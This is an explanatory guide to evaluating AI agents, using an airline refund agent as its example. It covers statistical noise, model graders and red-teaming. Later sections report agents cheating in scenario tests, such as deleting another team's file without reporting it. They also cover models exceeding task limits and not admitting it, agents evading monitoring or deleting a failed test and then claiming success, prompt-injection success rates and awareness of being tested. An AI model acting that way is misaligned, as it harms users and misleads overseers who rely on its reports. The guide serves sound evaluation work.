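Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this affects total scores. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One combination's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs exaggerates the usual difference between two runs, but two single runs of that combination would still typically differ by about two points, which is as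 much as many papers report as progress.

The airline can measure how much its own results vary by running the old agent twice on the same cases. If the second run passes six cases that the first failed and fails six that the first passed, much of the 14-to-6 split could be chance.

An organisation can then reduce the noise by running every case several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly across the questions from 0 to 1. Two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. So 200 cases with four runs each are better than 200 single runs but worse than 800 different cases. An analyst who counts those 200 cases as n = 800 in the formula will get an interval that is too narrow.

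Repeated runs are still good value for the airline, since another run costs much less than an hour of an expert's time. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, variation in each model's answers from run to run usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 puzzles, the smallest significant difference between two typical models is about 11 points without pairing their results by question, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated runs.

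Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, and it can change how well an agent performs. One of their models solved 31.4% of the tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero. The airline should therefore test the agent at the setting it will use with passengers.

### Cases that are not independent

The standard error formula assumes that test cases are independent, which is wrong if several cases test the same thing. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large (1.34 against 0.44), so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The same adjustment increased the standard error by 88% for a mathematics test that repeats the same problems in several languages, and by 10% for another reading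 test.

In the airline's comparison, suppose nine of the 14 fixed cases come from one storm and depend on the same rule. The new version then has closer to six independent fixes, against six breaks, so most of the evidence for an improvement disappears.

The usual remedy is to treat each storm or dispute as a unit. The software draws whole groups of related cases at random, with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies. The airline has to record which cases belong together when it writes them, because the groupings are hard to reconstruct later. These calculations also treat every mark as correct, so they leave out the uncertainty added by grading mistakes.

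### Trying many versions

A developer may try 20 wordings and keep the best. Suppose none of them makes a real difference, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With as much noise as in the airline's example, the best of the 20 would, by chance, beat the old version by about three points on average.

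Statistical corrections set a stricter standard when there are more comparisons. Holm's method, for instance, requires the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.0025. Chandrahas applied it to the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 comparisons between pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. Each of the three would have passed an ordinary test on its own. (Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't pair the answers. A paired analysis might have found fewer ties.)

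These corrections work only if someone counts every attempt, including those the developer quickly abandoned. It is often easier to let developers choose the best version using their own 140 cases, then test that version once on the 60 held-back cases. But 60 cases can reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points, so they can't confirm a gain of 4.

### Rare and severe failures

Suppose a severe failure, such as a payment to a stranger's card, happens at a rate p. The chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

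(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

After 200 cases with no such payment, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15 in every 1,000 requests. The true rate may well be much lower, but the test doesn't establish that. An agent that makes this mistake once in 1,000 cases has an 82% chance of getting through 200 without making it. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the airline would need about 3,000 independent cases with no failures. Running the same 200 cases 15 times would not meet that requirement.

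The airline can get a tighter bound if it knows which requests could cause the failure. Its 60 rare and costly cases give an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate within that group. The group makes up 2% of real requests, so the bound for all requests is 0.1%, provided that the failure can't occur anywhere else. An even better option is for the payment software to reject any card that wasn't used for the booking, because engineers can check that rule directly, without waiting for thousands of cases.

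### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The state approved it with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

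If the system makes no severe errors with its first 100 patients, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 3%. A system that makes a severe error with one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of making none in the first 100. After 500 patients without a severe error, the upper bound is 0.6%. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients. That would make about 600 in all and lower the upper bound to 0.5% if the system made no severe errors.

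These bounds apply only to errors that nobody has seen yet, and milder disagreements are likely. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. In an earlier Utah pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals that an AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Evaluators therefore have to define a severe error before they start counting.

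A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for this system, because it can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. The same record would be much less reassuring for a system prescribing drugs that can cause lasting harm. The company also says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those were independent, resembled Utah's patients and included no severe errors, the bound would be 0.03%. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to share data with the state and approved auditors for "statistical validation", so they could check whether those conditions hold.

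The weekly sample will be better at catching common mistakes than rare ones. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, an error that affects one patient in 1,000 would turn up about once during the year-long pilot. The company also has patients check in every week, and those reports may reveal a bad reaction sooner.

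## Who or what should mark the answers?

Programs should mark the answers they can check, and experts should decide what counts as a good answer for everything else. Model graders can then mark most of those remaining answers, but an organisation has to measure their errors before it relies on their marks. A simple formula corrects for some of those errors, although it can give badly wrong results if the system under test has changed since the errors were measured.

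### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | Cost and speed | Repeatability | Can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and checks of the final state | Almost free once written, instant | Same result every time | Amounts, cards, records, formats | Can't judge meaning or tone |
| Experts | Dollars and minutes per answer | They disagree with each other and revise their own marks | Nearly everything in their field | Scarce and slow |
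| Users' feedback | Free, but late and incomplete | Depends on who responds | Whether a reply was clear and polite | Users often can't tell whether the decision was right |
| Model graders | Usually cents and seconds per answer | Fairly good, but a second run can differ | Meaning, tone, completeness | Systematic errors |

Anthropic advises developers to pick the fastest and most reliable method that suits the task, and puts code-based checks first. In the case of the passenger who wants $640 on her husband's card, code can check everything except the explanation. Pan and colleagues suggest that rule-based checks are less common than human review among the teams they surveyed because customer support and compliance work often need judgement that such checks can't capture.

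User feedback is a poor guide to whether refund decisions are correct. A passenger who gets $280 too much will probably not complain, and a passenger may well press the thumbs-down button when the agent rightly refuses a refund. The airline can use feedback to find confusing replies, but not to count wrong payments.

Experts can judge almost everything, but they are expensive. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of model graders in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues paid annotators an average of $25 an hour to compare pairs of answers on five criteria and write down their reasons. Each pair took about 12 minutes and so cost about $5, and a specialist in fare rules would cost more.

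### How a model grader works

For the same passenger, the airline's grader would work roughly like this:

1. The airline's software sends a language model its instructions: mark this reply to a passenger, and ignore its length and style unless a criterion mentions them.
2. It adds a rubric, a list of specific criteria. The reply has to state that the airline owes $360, explain why it doesn't owe $640, and tell the passenger that staff will arrange the transfer.
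3. It adds a reference answer and the relevant paragraph of the policy, so that the grader can compare the reply with them instead of working out the refund itself.
4. It adds the conversation and the agent's reply.
5. The grader writes a short reason and a pass or fail for each criterion, in a fixed format.
6. An ordinary program reads the verdicts and combines them. If it can't read one, it should report an error and not count a pass.

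The last step matters more with weak models. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve graders, and their program could read between 63% and 100% of the verdicts, depending on the grader.

Developers can also show a grader two answers and ask which is better. This helps them choose between versions, but it doesn't show whether either version is good enough.

Graders' written reasons are weak evidence that a verdict is right, although they look like an audit trail. Mikhailov and colleagues found that graders often gave reasons that fitted their verdicts when those verdicts disagreed with people's preferences. Asking for reasons also didn't consistently improve agreement.

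### Position, length and self-preference

When a model compares two answers, their order can change which one it picks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles about science, and had four model graders compare the summaries in both orders. When the graders had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the result for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the grader and the layout of the prompt. The graders usually favoured the summary next to the article.

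These summaries were very similar and about equally long, so position may mostly act as a tie-breaker. Zarei and colleagues let the graders answer "equal" and had them assess each criterion before giving a verdict. Together, these changes cut disagreements between the two orders by 44–65%. The airline can avoid the problem by marking each reply on its own, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) did for replies from an AI dental hygiene coach.

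Longer answers also tend to win. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. This fell to 57% when they required every summary to be about a tenth as long as its article. A longer answer may be better, but Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of twelve graders chose the longer answer more often than people did on the same pairs.

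Self-preference means that a model marks its own answers more favourably than other graders do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32.

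Two remedies did little. Removing the rubric left the average at 1.26 places, and revealing the names reduced the effect by only 0.09. Hiding names therefore offers little protection, presumably because models respond to familiar style or reasoning rather than a label.

How much this matters depends on the kind of marking. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other models did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a 5-point scale. It apparently marked all the answers harshly, but its own a little less so. The ranking effect is a concern for an airline that uses one supplier's model to choose between two suppliers. For a pass-or-fail test of a single agent, the grader's general strictness is probably more important.

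The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Zarei and colleagues found none overall, but only one of their graders had also written summaries. Mikhailov and colleagues found it in nine of twelve pairings of a grader with a model from the same family. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of graders from different families, which should dilute self-preference. A panel won't remove an error that its members share, such as a preference for length. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, a majority vote did no better than the best single grader.

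A grader can also pass too many answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a policy assistant for students, a case fairly similar to the airline's. GPT-5.4 and human raters marked its answers from 0 to 2. Their average marks were similar for whether the retrieved documents supported an answer (1.67 and 1.63), but GPT-5.4 gave higher marks for correctness (1.44 against 1.24). On correctness, their agreement on individual answers was only slightly better than chance, at 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 was given the retrieved documents as context and may have had no way to detect when they were the wrong ones, which is a good reason to supply a reference answer.

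### Checking a grader against experts

To validate its grader, the airline has experts mark a set of replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compares their marks with the grader's. A random 200 replies might contain only 36 bad ones, too few to measure how well the grader catches them. So the airline adds bad replies from earlier versions of the agent until it has 100 good and 100 bad. It must not use the grader's verdicts to choose these replies, because that would distort the result.

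| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass (100 replies) | 95 | 5 |
| Experts fail (100 replies) | 40 | 60 |

The grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of good replies that it passes, here 0.95. Its specificity, c, is the share of bad replies that it fails, here 0.60. If t is the agent's true pass rate, the grader will pass a share p of all replies:

p = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

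Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

If the airline requires 85% of explanations to be acceptable and the grader passes exactly 85%, the estimated true rate is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%, which is below the pass mark. Among 1,000 explanations, about 818 are acceptable, and the grader passes 777 of them. It also passes 73 of the 182 unacceptable ones, for a total of 850.

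Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that a grader's errors can make the measured rate too high or too low. With the airline's figures, the grader overstates any true rate below about 89% and understates any rate above it. It also shrinks differences, so a real improvement of 4 points is measured as 2.2.

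Measuring only how often a grader agrees with experts would hide most of this. On the agent's normal mix of replies, the airline's grader would agree with the experts about 89% of the time, but a grader that passed every reply would agree 82% of the time and catch no bad ones. In Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark, the best grader matched people's choices 68.8% of the time, and always giving the most common answer would have matched 66.0%.

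Because s and c are estimates, the corrected rate is less certain than it looks. If n is the number of test cases, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad replies that the experts marked, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n + t²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)²c(1 − c)/m₀) / (s + c − 1)

With 200 test cases and the figures in the table above, this comes to 5.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 93%. The airline can't be sure that the agent fell short of the target. If the experts had spent the same effort marking the 200 test replies themselves, the interval would have been about 77% to 87%.

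Anthropic recommends using many automatically marked questions rather than a few marked by hand. Adding questions reduces random error, but it will not move the uncorrected 85% towards 82%.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected model grader gives a more precise estimate than experts alone, for the same number of expert labels. If the system's true rate is 90%, the grader's s and c must both be above about 0.93, even with unlimited test cases. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. For a single release decision on 200 cases, the airline may therefore do better to pay the experts to mark everything. A model grader saves more when the airline can measure s and c once and reuse them for months.

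### When the error rates shift

Reusing them is risky, because s and c describe how the grader handled one system's replies. Suppose the next version of the agent writes longer and more plausible explanations, and the grader now catches only 40% of the bad ones. The true rate is still 82%, but the grader passes 89%. Correcting with the old c gives 88%, which is comfortably above the pass mark even though the agent has not improved.

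*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which correcting the marks made the error larger. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large marked them. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the marks with the same pair of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind.

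This happens because the formula divides by s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Here it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. A mismatch between the two systems causes a larger error when this quantity is smaller.

Fiedler recommends reporting s and c, with their uncertainty, for each system in a comparison, and drawing a weaker conclusion if they are low or differ. He also tested PPI++, which starts from experts' marks on each system's own answers and refines them using the model's marks. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

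Two versions of the same refund agent will usually be more alike than models from different companies. One exception is a change of the underlying model, after which the airline should have experts mark new replies before it relies on the old correction.

### When experts disagree or change their minds

The formula treats the experts' marks as the truth, so the result depends on whose marks they are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model grader's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the low correlation. They seem to have been judging something else, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the model's did.

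The airline's refunds and complaints teams may similarly disagree about what makes a good explanation. As in the pilot of the test cases, two people should mark each validation reply independently and then settle their disagreements. The airline should record who the markers were. Until the markers agree on a criterion, the airline can't show that any grader applies it correctly.

People also change their criteria as they read outputs. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out names from 100 tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by marking. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The models in the study are old, but the finding is about people, so it probably still holds.

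The drift took two forms. Some participants added criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that contained anything other than proper nouns, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One participant failed an output that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier marks.

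This is in some tension with the advice to fix the pass mark before seeing any results. A workable compromise is to let the criteria change during the pilot, when nobody is deciding on a release, and then freeze them. The experts then re-mark the pilot replies under the final wording, and the airline measures s and c again. If a serious new kind of failure appears later, the airline should add a criterion for it and rerun the old version of the agent under that criterion too.

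### Sending doubtful cases to experts

The airline could also have experts read only the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest, as two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did.

Suppose the airline's agent sends 1,000 explanations a week, and the grader marks 850 of them with high confidence. The experts read the other 150, plus a 5% sample of the 850, which is 43 more. At five minutes each, that takes about 16 hours, compared with 83 hours to read all 1,000.

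The random sample is the only check on mistakes the grader makes confidently, but a busy team will be tempted to drop it. If the experts find two wrong verdicts among the 43, the best estimate is about 40 among the 850, though anything from about 10 to 130 is plausible. Combining samples over several weeks gives a more precise estimate, and the samples also provide recent expert marks for updating s and c.

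Confidence scores may be a poor way to identify doubtful cases. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that model graders were generally overconfident, reporting more extreme differences between systems than specialists did. The airline can add simpler triggers for staff review, such as a large refund, a disagreement between two graders, or a verdict that changes on a second run. Staff need to see risky cases before the agent pays, because a later review won't recover the money.

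### Can model graders replace people?

Interest in model graders grew after Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that strong models agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. The best recent evidence for replacing expert graders with models comes from comparing how well models agree with experts and how well experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, while weaker models had lower correlations, down to 0.43.

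*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that a model could replace one human rater on 91 of 103 criteria for marking students' answers without lowering agreement in the group. That count is generous, because a criterion qualified if any one of many combinations of model, prompt and replaced rater worked. Models may also be better than crowdworkers, the cheapest human alternative. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two model graders agreed with experts more closely than crowdworkers did on three of four criteria for summaries.

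In the clinical study, by contrast, model graders and medical specialists judged exactly the same comparisons. The models mostly agreed with the specialists on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5's ratings had an average correlation of −0.2 with the specialists' ratings, largely because it favoured its own answers.

Correlation is also a weak standard for a release decision. A grader that gave every reply one point more than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them and still pass replies that they would fail. Soundness was the only one of the six qualities on which GPT-6 Astra fell short of the experts' agreement with each other, and it is probably the closest of the six to whether a refund explanation is correct.

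There is a fairly strong case for having a model do most of the reading, at least where the model is capable and has a reference answer, and someone has checked its marks on similar work. The case for doing without experts is much weaker, because every favourable result above depends on experts' marks to show that the model was right. To catch unacceptable outcomes, the airline should not rely on a grader that misses 40% of bad replies. A program can catch every payment to the wrong card, and a person should read any reply that may have disclosed someone else's travel plans.

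## What does red-teaming find that a fixed test does not?

Red-teaming finds failures that nobody thought to write a test for, because the testers can follow up whatever looks promising instead of working through a list. It gives much weaker evidence of how often those failures happen. The success rates that vendors publish depend heavily on how many attempts they allowed and how they judged the results, so buyers can rarely compare figures from two vendors.

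### How it differs from other tests

Red-teaming is a search for inputs and situations in which a system fails or does harm. A red team changes its approach after every reply, unlike the airline's 200 refund cases, which stay the same from run to run. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), defines red-teaming as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and treats it separately from automated evaluation.

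Microsoft's AI red team, one of the larger documented programmes, dates from 2018 and had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) distinguish this work from safety benchmarking. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they measure kinds of harm that are already known. Red-teaming takes far more human effort, and can find new kinds of harm or ones that arise only where a particular product is used.

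A security penetration test looks for ways into an organisation's computers and accounts. Red-teaming overlaps with this. In one video product, Microsoft's red team found an outdated software component, a weakness unrelated to the model. But a penetration tester might ignore an airline's AI agent promising someone a free flight, because nobody has broken into anything.

Ordinary quality checks cover normal requests and accidental faults, such as a slow tool or an odd phrasing. A red team tests what happens when someone tries to make the agent fail, or when an honest passenger is in a situation the designers didn't foresee. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when an honest user triggers a harmful reply by accident than when an attacker gets the same reply on purpose.

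### Red-teaming the refund agent

Microsoft's team starts from the harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it, which makes the findings more likely to matter in practice. For the airline, three harms are enough for a first round: the agent pays the wrong person, discloses a customer's data, or promises something outside the policy. The airline also decides which system the team will test (the version it plans to release, in its own chat window, with dummy bookings and cards), which kinds of people the testers will imitate, and how long they have. It should record what the test leaves out, such as attacks on the model's supplier.

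The testers need different kinds of knowledge. Fraud staff know how people have cheated human clerks, and complaints staff know which rules honest passengers misunderstand. Passengers bring circumstances that both groups may miss, such as writing in halting English or trying to cancel a trip for a husband who has just died. Microsoft's team has tested how chatbots respond to users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one, and is writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

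Automated tools can vary and repeat what people have found. Microsoft built a free toolkit called PyRIT for this, because it had too many products for fully manual testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues still oppose removing people from the process. In their experience, a model grader can recognise hate speech but is less reliable in specialist fields like medicine, where they rely on experts.

Testers record each finding in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the version of the agent, the full conversation, the trace and the harm. They also repeat the test, because a single failure doesn't show how likely that failure is. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and counted the results.

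The airline then rates each finding by how much harm one occurrence does, who could cause it, and whether the airline could undo it. Three invented findings show what the record might contain:

| Finding | Who could cause it | Failures in 20 repeats | Severity | Repair | Regression test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund goes to a stranger's card | A fraudster | 2 | Critical | Payment software rejects any card that didn't pay for the booking | No payment; open staff case |
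| Agent reveals someone else's travel dates | A former partner | 5 | Critical | Booking tool returns nothing until the passenger passes an identity check | No itinerary in the reply or the trace |
| Agent promises compensation that the policy doesn't allow | Any passenger | 9 | High | Agent may quote only amounts that a policy tool returns | Every amount in the reply matches the policy |

The failure in the third finding costs the least per case, but it needs no attacker and happens nearly half the time. Air Canada had to pay damages for this kind of mistake.

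At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams make the repairs. The first two repairs in the table change ordinary software, so they work no matter how persuasive the passenger is. Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions would be easier, but the model might not follow it.

The airline turns a finding into a regression test by writing it up in the same format as its refund cases. The test needs several versions of the request, because a developer can easily block one wording and leave the fault in place. It also needs many runs, because an unrepaired agent that sends the refund to a stranger's card one time in ten still has nearly a 5% chance of passing 29 runs in a row.

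Repairs can cause new faults. After the second repair, the agent might refuse to tell passengers about their own flights. So the airline reruns its 200 ordinary cases and then has the red team test the agent again. Bullwinkel and colleagues call these rounds break-fix cycles, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also recommends repeating the exercise, especially after a structural change to the application.

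### What a success rate for attacks means

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate in most studies is the share of harmful goals that testers achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Studies differ in how many attempts they allow at each goal. When they allow several, one success is enough, as in pass@k, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance over 392 attempts. In one comparison, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival one, but they had counted a goal as achieved if any of 392 responses met it, while judging the rival method on a single response.

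Suppose two vendors test the airline's agent on the same 100 goals. The first allows one attempt at each and reports 4%, and the second allows 50 and reports 87%. Both can be right if every attempt at every goal has a 4% chance of success (1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87). But if attempts at four of the goals always succeed and attempts at the other 96 always fail, the second vendor will also report 4%. The airline therefore can't convert one figure into the other without the results for each goal.

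Results also depend on the choice of goals. One published set of requests meant to break AI companies' rules includes ten about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of these would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high attack success rate on those ten is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

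Attack success rates also depend on the judge, usually a person or a model grader, who decides whether an attack worked. The judge's errors distort these rates in the same way as a grader's errors distort pass rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge assesses 80% of the results correctly for both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors differ between the systems. The judge recognises 76% of the real successes against the first system and 90% against the second, but also counts 16% and 30% of the failed attacks as successes. Earlier researchers found a similar difference between real models. Their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

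Public contests show how much red-teaming results depend on effort. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran one with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in spring 2025. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and succeeded 62,000 times. Only 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but that is an average of about 2,800 successes per model. The attackers' skill also matters. In another set of contest results, reported in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model.

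Even one company's figures can look contradictory. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 11.4% of attempts against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a figure of 94.3% for the same model in Gray Swan's benchmark for malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, apparently with 15 attempts allowed. Both figures are correct, but each would give a buyer a very different impression of the model if seen alone.

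A comparison is fair if the same tester uses the same goals, number of attempts and rules for success on both systems, and checks the judge's errors separately for each. The airline can meet those conditions when it compares its own agent before and after a repair, but they are much harder to meet when it compares results from two vendors' brochures.

### Agents that cheat on ordinary tasks

Some failures happen without an attacker. A scenario test gives an agent an ordinary task that it could easily finish by breaking a rule, and checks whether it breaks the rule.

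Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of this kind for 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

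GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although both are Google models, so a buyer can't rely on the supplier's name.

Small differences near the top mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as one that cheated now and then in all of them. The airline would want to know which scenario it was, since an agent that oversteps only when it is short of disk space is no great danger to refunds. (Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but also sells private ones to AI developers.)

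AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to break into a simulated system within set limits. AISI counts going outside those limits as cheating, and every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These rates can't be compared with Gray Swan's figures, because the tasks, the definition and the models all differ. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds, since the model it uses to review the runs may miss some attempts. NIST likewise describes its own counts of cheating as what its review tool detected, not as a claim about how any model behaves in general.

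AISI also asked the models about their conduct. The models didn't consistently report that they had cheated, and they described cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. The airline therefore shouldn't rely on asking its agent whether it followed the rules, and has to compare the trace and the final records with the policy.

People and model graders can miss cheating too. To address this, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into its tasks and uses software to detect automatically when an agent takes one. The airline could similarly give the test agent access to a supervisor's override that it does not have permission to use, and log every use.

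### Does the agent know it is a test?

All these tests rely on an agent behaving as it would in real use. An agent that recognises a test might be more careful than usual, which would make a good result misleading. Or it might be less careful because it thinks the money and the passengers are imaginary.

Evidence from real use is a partial check on results from artificial scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and of overselling success in roughly another 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. These cases show that misbehaviour also occurs outside artificial scenarios. But Zhang's tasks and definitions differ from Gray Swan's and AISI's, so comparing the percentages wouldn't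 show whether agents change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

The airline can check this directly and cheaply by running the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. In the first version, the passenger is called "Test Test", the card number is all zeros and the flight doesn't exist. In the second, the dummy records look just like real ones. If the agent refuses improper refunds much more often in the first version, the airline's earlier results overstated how reliably it refuses them.

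It can also compare the test results with live traffic. Suppose the agent refuses 97% of improper requests in the test but only 88% in the first month after release. The agent may have recognised that it was being tested, or real passengers may have been more persistent than the invented ones. Someone has to read the traces to find out why the rates differ.

### Is it unsystematic, or done for show?

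In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed recent cases of red-teaming in the AI industry and the research literature and found it unclear what the term means or what role the practice can play in regulation. They consider red-teaming valuable, but think treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", or measures that look protective but don't protect much. They offer a bank of questions for planning these exercises.

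The criticism is hard to dismiss, because a company can truthfully say it red-teamed a product whether the testing took an afternoon or six months. Even Microsoft's unusually detailed account, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, is mainly about method. It reports how many products they tested, but not how many weaknesses they found or how many the product teams fixed, so an outsider can't tell how well the programme works.

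Red-teaming is also unsystematic, because the findings depend on who is searching and how much time they have. A team that finds nothing may have tested a safe agent or looked in the wrong places.

The airline can roughly estimate how many faults remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The simplest estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five. If only three faults appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 100. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones, so the true total is probably higher.

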